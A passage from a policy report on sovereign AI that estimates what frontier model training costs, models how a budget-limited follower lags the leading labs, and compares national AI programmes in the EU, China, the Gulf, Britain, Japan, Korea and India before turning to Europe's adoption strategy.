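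*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says the total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and learns from the results. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that "most" may exclude the largest models, Fable and Mythos, which could have used more. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. At $2 per chip-hour, training that model would cost about $2 billion.

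Anthropic had filed to go public a few weeks earlier, so it had a reason to look efficient. But it is also asking for regulation that would cover more of its own models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said regulation of large developers should start at 10^25 operations and that this might affect Anthropic more than most. The Biden-era export rule would not have covered most of the models Anthropic released this year.

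A large state could therefore pay for a run like Anthropic's, but it might not get a model as good as Claude. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If a newcomer's methods need three times as many operations to reach the same quality, its run would cost $420 million instead of $140 million. The newcomer may also not know which methods it lacks.

Some of the most valuable methods apply after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan uses these cases to show how much reinforcement learning can improve a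 model.

Developers guard this knowledge closely. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Know-how still spreads when researchers change employers or publish papers, but what reaches newcomers is late and incomplete.

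### What the price of a run leaves out

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that it had trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, which came to $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with the billions that American labs were spending.

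Those experiments usually cost more than the final run. Researchers try changes on a small model, drop the ones that don't help, and test the promising ones again on larger models. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released accounted for a minority of that spending.

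Small experiments can also understate how much a design would help at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The design might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. A team that could afford only the smaller run might drop the idea.

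Large runs sometimes fail. If the $140 million run in the example failed halfway through and had to start over, $70 million would be wasted. Staff can cost more than the run. Employing 500 researchers and engineers at an average of $500,000 each costs $250 million a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that staff made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models, and energy only 2 to 6%.

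Training data can be free or very expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, more than ten times the cost of the example run, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Electricity costs much less. The 140-megawatt cluster would use about 97,000 megawatt-hours during the run, which would cost about $10 million at $100 per megawatt-hour. Getting a grid connection of that size may be harder than paying for the electricity.

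Once the model is finished, the developer needs more chips to serve users. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third of that went to serving customers. Most of it, more than $4.4 billion, went to research and development, which is enough for about thirty training runs at $140 million each.

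These proportions allow a rough estimate of a newcomer's annual budget. If it did one training run of 10^26 operations a year, and that run took a tenth of its research computing, its research computing would cost $1.4 billion. Computing made up 57 to 70% of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to an Epoch AI breakdown reported by Awesome Capital (2026). At similar proportions, the newcomer would spend $2 billion to $2.4 billion a year in total before it served many users. If chips cost $5.70 an hour and nothing else changed, the total would be nearly $5 billion.

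### The size of the leaders

Several governments could afford $5 billion a year for something they considered vital, but the leading companies spend far more. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly than Anthropic's, at about threefold a year.

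Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). To help pay for its plans, it turned to the stock market. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a sale of 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise at least $56 billion before fees.

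OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by how many H100s it could replace. If OpenAI could use all of them for the example run, it would finish in under two days. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres puts Colossus 2 first among those in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, more than six times the power of the 100,000-chip cluster. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that growth continued, a cluster that took a state two years to build would have, when finished, about a seventh of the share of world capacity it would have had when ordered.

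The European Commission's estimate of "hundreds of billions of euro" for a European frontier capacity looks plausible beside these figures. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on computing. Five years at that rate, with no further growth, would cost $200 billion.

The leading developers can pay such sums because they have customers and investors. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times its computing bill. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and covered the difference with outside money. A new national developer would start with few customers, so its government might have to cover most of the cost for years. The developer would also be asking local businesses to buy a weaker model than they could rent from abroad.

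Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading labs commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. A loss of investor confidence could slow them down and make it easier for others to keep up. It could also interrupt service to the foreign customers who depend on them.

### Cheaper models and a moving frontier

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about 0.04 cents a question. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, a hospital that pays $1.3 million this year for a fixed amount of AI work would pay $100,000 for the same work next year.

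Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price falls five- to ten-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a rate of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. The trend also describes the price of using finished models, and developers pay for training separately. In the o3-mini example, the cheaper model also came from OpenAI. A country that restricts itself to its own models gets the lower price only if its developers can match such improvements.

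The top score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Kaplan's disclosure makes that trend a poor guide to what a typical leading model costs today, but leading developers' total spending is still rising steeply.

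A simple model shows what these trends mean for a follower with a fixed budget. Suppose that better methods and cheaper chips multiply the useful computing that a dollar buys by g every year, for leader and follower alike. The leader also multiplies its spending by s every year. If it starts with R times the follower's budget, its advantage in useful computing after t years is R × s^t. Since the leader's own useful computing grows by a factor of s × g a year, the follower is behind by

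L = (ln R + t ln s) ÷ (ln s + ln g) years.

Anthropic's spending growth suggests s = 4. The value of g is harder to estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance nearly threefold a year up to 2023. Cheaper chips add to this, so g = 4 is a reasonable guess. A follower with $2.5 billion a year has a sixteenth of Anthropic's current computing budget, so R = 16.

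With these values, the follower starts one year behind and falls another six months behind every year. After two years, it has a model as good as the leader's is today. After three, it is two and a half years behind, or 35 points on Epoch's index if the frontier keeps its present pace. For comparison, OpenAI gained about 10 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025.

The result depends heavily on know-how. If the leaders keep their best methods secret and the follower's useful computing only doubles each year, the follower falls another nine months behind each year instead of six. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. That would favour the leaders further, because they can use their strongest models before anyone else.

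Clawdbytes reports that fourfold annual growth in computing would soon require the world's AI investment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. If the leaders' spending grew by only 50% a year, the follower would fall behind more slowly, losing less than three months a year. Four states that pooled budgets of $2.5 billion each would start six months behind instead of twelve, but they would still lose six months a year unless their joint budget grew.

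The calculation uses useful computing as a stand-in for model quality and assumes that the follower trains every model from scratch. Starting from another developer's open-weight model could save much of the cost, but the follower would then depend on that developer to keep releasing open-weight models.

A two-year lag might not matter to a hospital that needs its notes transcribed, but it could leave a bank more vulnerable to attackers with the newest models, even as the bank's own tools improve.

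## What national programmes have achieved, and how regions compare

Few governments are trying to match what Anthropic or OpenAI spends, but many are funding smaller projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data collections 9%.

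Ten countries account for about 90% of the investment that CNAS could trace, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already paid out, so a large announced project can count for as much as a finished data centre.

The share of projects naming at least one foreign partner fell from about 70% in April 2026 to 63% in August. The fall may be an early sign of independence, or new projects may not have chosen their suppliers yet. In August, four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects, involved an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

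### The European Union

In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a programme that aims to mobilise €200 billion, most of it private money that officials hope to attract. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the Commission followed with the European Technological Sovereignty Package, which contains two proposed laws. The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years (Chandler, *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*, 2026). The Chips Act 2.0 would support the design and manufacture of advanced chips and limit permit procedures to 12 months (Jones Day, *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets*, 2026).

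The European Parliament debated the package on 16 June, according to AK Europa. Parliament and the member states must approve both laws, which usually takes more than a year.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories, but notes that these are mostly targets for mobilising money. *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty ‘package’* (Le Maistre, 2026) found no sign of any capital commitments in the package.

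The EU's first Chips Act is a reason for caution about such targets. It took effect in 2023 and was meant to give Europe 20% of the world chip market by 2030. Two years later, the EU's auditors said Europe was very unlikely to reach that share and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. They also noted that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the expected funding, and the rest depended on member states and companies. Intel cancelled the largest planned factory, in Magdeburg, in 2025.

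| EU programme | Headline sum | Public money behind it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion | A minority of the total | A target |
| Technological Sovereignty Package | €420 billion in three main targets | Depends largely on the 2028–2034 EU budget | Two proposed laws |
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion firmly committed by the EU; member states expected to match it | No contracts awarded |
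| AI factories | €2.6 billion | EU and national funds | 19 under way in 16 countries |

The headline sums overlap, since gigafactories appear in the first three rows, so adding them up would count some money more than once.

The AI factories are the only part of the EU's programme that exists so far. They are computing centres, mostly built around public supercomputers, that give start-ups and researchers free support. The €2.6 billion figure comes from slides for prospective gigafactory bidders by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. EuroHPC has put twelve supercomputers into service, including Germany's JUPITER.

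The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be much larger. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for up to seven, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. If all seven are built, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total and, Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, would more than double the EU's AI computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000 chips.

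Private consortia would build and run the sites. The public sector would be what EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls an anchor customer, buying computing time in advance to reduce investors' risk. The plan is for about €10 billion of public purchases to attract €20 billion of private money. This protects taxpayers from owning half-empty data centres, but private investors still have to believe that paying customers will come. Most of the public share also depends on an EU budget that does not start until 2028. If member states match the EU's firm commitment of €1 billion, the secure public money comes to €2 billion, or 7% of the planned €30 billion total.

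The tender has gone slowly so far. Eighteen member states signed the procurement agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, and bids were due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the deadline had moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived. The absence of bids at that point is weak evidence of failure, since consortia rarely submit bids of this size three weeks early.

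The next postponement is more worrying because some governments had not yet secured their share of the funding. On 5 November EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the first of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported another extension on 30 November, to 30 December, presumably for the second lot. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, and the first sites would open about 18 months later.

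The chips for the EU's gigafactories will come mainly from American companies. CDE Almería, an EU information centre in Spain, reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, following up on the EU's trade deal with Washington. In the August 2025 joint statement on that deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The letters bind neither the companies nor the US Commerce Department, which could still require an export licence.

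### Mistral and the 15% target

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's best-known model developer. Its largest shareholder is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and other governments use them. CNAS found that when countries adapt a foreign model for national use, they most often choose Meta's Llama, with Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second.

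In 2026 Mistral also began building its own computing capacity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, for a data centre outside Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power. Mistral aims for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, about a fifth of the power of Colossus 2.

Each GB300 does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100. If Mistral used the site for nothing else, it could complete the 10^26-operation training run priced in the previous section in about twelve weeks. A shortage of chips for one large run is therefore no longer the main reason Mistral trails the leaders, which spend far more on the research behind each run.

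Mistral's loan comes to about $60,000 per chip. At that price, the gigafactories' 600,000 chips would cost $36 billion, close to their €30 billion budget. If the loan covered only part of the cost of Mistral's site, the gigafactories will need more money than the Commission has planned for.

Some prominent Europeans think the effort is far too small. In September 2026 a group that included Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, a former EU competition commissioner, published a *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. It calls for Europe to raise its share of the world's AI data-centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026).

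Europe would have to much more than triple its capacity to triple its share to 15%, because world capacity is also growing. If world capacity doubled every year for four years, which is slower than its recent growth, it would be 16 times as large, and Europe would need 48 times its present capacity. Even if world capacity grew by only 50% a year over the same period, Europe would need 15 times its present capacity. The seven gigafactories would a little more than double Europe's present capacity.

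Europe could reach 15% without gaining much control if American cloud companies owned most of the new data centres. The target makes most sense as a measure of whether Europeans can get enough computing power.

### China

Outside the United States, only China has models close to the frontier. SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) reports Stanford's AI Index finding that the American lead had almost disappeared by April, before Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale. The size of the measured gap depends on the test.

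In July the British and American government testing institutes measured the hacking ability of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. On a separate test with 41 flaws in a web browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so about twenty times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

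China reached this position with both public and private money. The state has concentrated on chips. Three rounds of a national semiconductor fund, the first in 2014, have a combined capital of nearly 690 billion yuan (about $95 billion). In 2025 the government added a fund of 60 billion yuan for AI, and several cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time. Private companies have paid for most of the models. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI over three years, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the export controls of October 2022.

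These companies also had a very large home market with little American competition. China blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI stopped serving Chinese developers through its API in 2024. A Chinese bank that wanted a good model had to use a domestic one or run an open-weight one. European developers' customers have had more alternatives.

The effect of American chip controls is harder to judge. Some argue that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with the first controls, and rewrote low-level software to work around this. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for the company than money. The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese models. The chipmakers gained customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best products, while the models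 might have been better with more chips.

China also has binding AI rules. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public has had to register it, pass a security assessment and ensure that the chatbot's answers respect "core socialist values". Regulators had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label content made with AI. The 2023 rules exempt research and models that the public cannot use, so a laboratory can train a model first and deal with the regulator when it wants to launch. Complying with censorship is a heavy burden, but it differs from the testing and documentation that the AI Act requires.

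No foreign government can switch off a Chinese model that runs in China, but China still depends on foreign technology for its chips. Its developers have relied on Nvidia hardware, some of it rented in third countries, and the US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals. Chinese factories make advanced chips with older ASML machines because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its newest type to China.

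### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment essay *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026). This total includes foreign investments that add no computing power in the Emirates. The domestic spending has supported several open-weight model families, including Falcon, Jais and K2 Think, and data centres such as the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

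The Emirates first tried to work with both the United States and China. In 2023 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced chips to the country, partly because of its ties to Chinese technology companies. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads much of the national programme, then agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

The two governments made the exchange more explicit in a partnership they announced in May 2025. The Tony Blair Institute describes it as giving the Emirates access to American frontier computing in return for accepting export controls and limits on cooperation with China. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it hosts at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided it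 met security and reporting requirements.

Joshi concludes that the Emirates exchanged reliance on China for deeper reliance on the United States. She also argues that the country gained influence by hosting American supercomputers and owning stakes in American firms. That influence may help when the US government decides on chip licences, but it did not preserve Emirati users' access to Fable 5 in June 2026, when all users lost the model.

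Saudi Arabia is following a similar route, a few years behind. Its state-owned company HUMAIN, launched in 2025, plans to spend more than $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of data centres, Woodward and Rogoyski report. That capacity would cost about $84 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, which is consistent with the budget. On the same day as G42, HUMAIN received permission to buy 35,000 chips, under similar conditions. It also develops Arabic-language models, but most of the programme has yet to be built.

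The US government now promotes arrangements like these as "sovereign AI". In its American AI Exports Program, partners decide how to set up the systems and which rules govern their use. But Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that the underlying chips, frontier models and clouds remain American or under American control, even when the data centres are abroad.

### Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India

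Talent alone has not given Britain control over frontier AI. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts British public contracts for AI at $1.6 billion between 2013 and 2024, compared with $505 million for Germany and $320 million for France. The most visible result of recent spending is Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips.

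In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Britain the largest AI ecosystem without its own infrastructure. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) notes that the criticism was somewhat self-serving, since Britain would fill the gap largely with Nvidia's chips. Three months later, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in the country. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) warn that British innovation ends up building capabilities for overseas businesses, and that public spending can deepen the dependence it is supposed to reduce.

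In 2024, Canada announced C$2 billion for AI computing. C$240 million of this went to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses, to buy computing power in a new Ontario data centre. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, runs the data centre. Canada has no general AI law, because the government's bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

Japan has the second-largest disclosed programme, after the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 its government promised ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for AI and chips by 2030. Much of the money supports chip factories, including those of Rapidus, a new company that plans to make advanced chips with technology from IBM. Japan's 2025 AI law sets goals and imposes no fines. Companies such as Preferred Networks have built Japanese-language models, but none is near the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the strategy as selective,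 with Japan paying for fallback capability in some areas and otherwise remaining part of global supply chains.

South Korea has gone further than the others in building models from scratch. Its science ministry runs a competition in which consortia develop national models. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's entry contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. SK Telecom developed its A.X K1 model in the same programme. Its consortium includes Rebellions, a Korean AI chipmaker, but SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia H200s that it bought itself. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 newer chips to the Korean government and Korean companies.

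India has eleven projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, on a modest budget. Singh and Sengupta put the budget of the government's IndiaAI Mission at about $1.14 billion. By early 2026 the mission offered researchers and companies 38,000 chips, all from American firms, according to Joshi. The best-known model developer is Sarvam, which has government support and aims to cover India's 22 official languages. Rural patients use Sarvam's technology to book appointments and consult doctors over WhatsApp.

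In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to build a supercomputer in India. The Emirates will pay for it, the chips will be American, and Indian law will govern the data. Joshi presents the deal as a model of "managed interdependence", in which countries accept some foreign suppliers but choose them and set the terms. India gains computing power it could not easily afford and legal control over its use. But the deal also makes India depend on the Emirates as well as the United States, which can still refuse to license more chips.

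### Comparing the regions

| Region | Binding AI rules | Public money for capacity | Leading domestic models | Main foreign control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, GDPR | €30 billion gigafactory plan; about €1 billion of EU money firm | Mistral's | US chips, clouds and frontier models |
| China | Registration, content and labelling rules | About $95 billion in chip funds, $8 billion in an AI fund | Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, near the frontier | US chip controls; foreign chipmaking machines |
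| UAE | No general AI law | $148 billion reported, partly abroad | Falcon, K2 Think | US chips and security terms |
| Saudi Arabia | No general AI law | More than $100 billion planned | HUMAIN's Arabic models | US chips and security terms |
| Britain | No general AI law; close equivalent of the GDPR | $1.6 billion in contracts, 2013–2024 | None near the frontier under British ownership | US chips, clouds and frontier models |
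| Canada | No general AI law | C$2 billion announced | Cohere's | US chips and clouds |
| Japan | AI law without fines | ¥10 trillion planned, much of it for chips | Preferred Networks' and others | US chips and frontier models |
| South Korea | AI law with small fines, not yet enforced | About ₩10 trillion for AI in the 2026 budget | A.X K1 and rivals | US chips |
| India | No general AI law | $1.14 billion | Sarvam's | US chips and clouds; Emirati funding |

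The spending figures cover different years and purposes, and only the British figure consists entirely of signed contracts, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

Countries with light AI rules are no less dependent on foreign providers than countries with strict ones, which suggests that strict rules are not the main cause of dependence. Britain, Canada, Japan, India and the Gulf states have no general AI law with fines, and all rely on American chips and frontier models. China has had binding rules on chatbots since 2023 and produced its best models afterwards. Within Europe, Mistral grew in Paris under the GDPR and now the AI Act, while Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, has no independent company of the same standing. That comparison depends on one start-up, whose founders could have chosen London.

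South Korea's experience shows that a country can pass an AI law while funding model development, but it is too early to tell how the law affects developers. The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, a month after SK Telecom released A.X K1. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

The Chinese case also does not show that the AI Act plays no part in Europe's dependence. China's rules apply when a company launches a product for the public, and Chinese developers could tolerate them because foreign rivals were absent. A European developer bears its compliance costs while competing with Google and OpenAI for every customer. The comparison therefore shows that strict rules alone are not enough to make a region dependent, but it does not rule out that they make a difficult position somewhat worse.

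Heavy spending has not ended dependence either. The Emirates has reportedly spent more, relative to its size, than any other dependent state, but Washington still decides how many chips it gets and on what conditions. Japan ranks second in disclosed investment but has no frontier model. CNAS found that all the national models built from scratch are far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

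Some of these smaller models are still useful. Switzerland trained one called Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, so the canton doesn't need a foreign provider for that work. The adapted model translates these documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

CNAS is right that national data centres shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another, but it understates how much this helps. A country that runs downloaded models on its own chips has far longer to find another supplier than one that relies on an API. The benefit is smaller when an American company operates the data centre, as in Abu Dhabi.

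The Tony Blair Institute goes further than CNAS and considers frontier-scale capability neither feasible nor necessary for most countries. It describes a three-way trade-off between control over domestic systems, access to the best capability, and coherence among a government's policies. It argues that governments will fall behind mainly by failing to use AI widely. The institute's preference for partnership over self-reliance suits a major donor, Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, a seller of sovereign clouds. But Carnegie and CNAS have reached similar conclusions about self-sufficiency, and the record of national programmes supports them. Whether wide use of foreign models makes a country stronger or more exposed is a separate question. The EU has also made wider adoption one of its aims.

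The two producer states, China and the United States, both have a very large home market, plenty of capital, many researchers, and enough land and power for enormous data centres. They differ in regulation and public spending on AI, so neither factor explains what separates them from other countries. China combines binding rules with heavy state support. The United States has light federal rules, and its government spent only about $20 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while American private investors put in $286 billion in 2025 alone.

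Differences in capital, energy, talent and market size could each explain effects that seem to come from rules or subsidies. The EU has a large population but lacks capital. The Gulf has capital and energy but few researchers and a small home market. Britain has researchers, but its power is expensive. India has many users, but they generate little revenue. Talent may become easier to find, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite an AI Index finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though this does not show that they are moving to Paris or Riyadh instead.

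Dependence may also influence policy, rather than the other way around. Governments fund sovereign AI because they worry about dependence, so the most exposed countries may spend the most. A comparison would then show high spending alongside high dependence even if the spending was reducing dependence. Governments may likewise find it politically easier to regulate foreign AI companies when their countries have few of their own.

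Only one of the nine cases, China, has models near the frontier, so comparing them cannot separate these influences. Every distinctive feature of China, from its chip fund to its censorship, coincides with its success, whether or not it contributed. Most programmes may also be too young to judge. Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, began its first services in 2016, sixteen years after Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Three years into that effort, Galileo had been the subject of large announcements but had no satellites.

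## Building on foreign models and keeping a fallback

A region that cannot match the leading developers can still try to benefit from their models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026 that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from the 2025 address, which presented European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

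### The case for adoption

Developers pay most of the cost of building frontier models. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025, and a European factory that rents one of its models benefits from that spending for a usage fee. Von der Leyen argues that Europe also has something valuable to combine with the rented model. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech, promises initiatives for sectors such as health, transport and advanced manufacturing, where "we have the data". A developer can train on most of the public internet, but it doesn't have a turbine maker's thirty years of fault records. The turbine maker can keep much of the gain from AI because a rival with the same model can't offer the same product without those records. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026) reports that she made the same case for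 manufacturing data at an EU summit in Dublin in November.

The EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, turned this argument into a plan. He had meant to deliver a report in March 2027 but presented a shorter "blueprint" on 30 November 2026 because AI was advancing so quickly. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he considers Europe far behind in developing AI but still able to gain a great deal from using it, if it starts within 12 to 18 months.

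EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists Snabe's six priority sectors: health, transport, agri-food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. He proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to take within a year. He wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) adds that he wants faster certification. The Commission has said only that it will review his recommendations.

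Besides adoption, Snabe's blueprint includes a European chip-design house, European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity, and a target of 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2030, the same share that Aghion and Vestager's group called for in September. These will take longer than Snabe's 18-month window, which closes by the end of May 2028. The first AI gigafactories would open in the second half of that year if the Commission keeps to its timetable. Until then, most European companies that follow his advice will run foreign models, largely on foreign clouds.

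Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens (观察者网, *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？*, 2026), which is betting heavily on industrial AI (Forsdick, *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, 2026). He knows factories well, but Siemens would benefit if governments followed his plan.

Greater adoption raises the cost of a cut-off, but it usually raises the gains by more. If the hospital group in the earlier example doubled its use of AI, its gains would rise from $1 million to $2 million a month, and the cost of a three-month interruption would rise from $2.4 million to $4.8 million. The extra use would bring in $12 million in a normal year and add $2.4 million to the loss in a year with an interruption, so the group would come out ahead even if one happened every year. This calculation leaves out whether the hospitals could still manage without AI. A hospital that has dismissed its typists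 can't rehire them quickly, and delays in filing notes can harm patients.

A region may also struggle to stay good at using a technology it does not know how to build. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to sustain an advantage in applied AI.

### Lovable and the application layer

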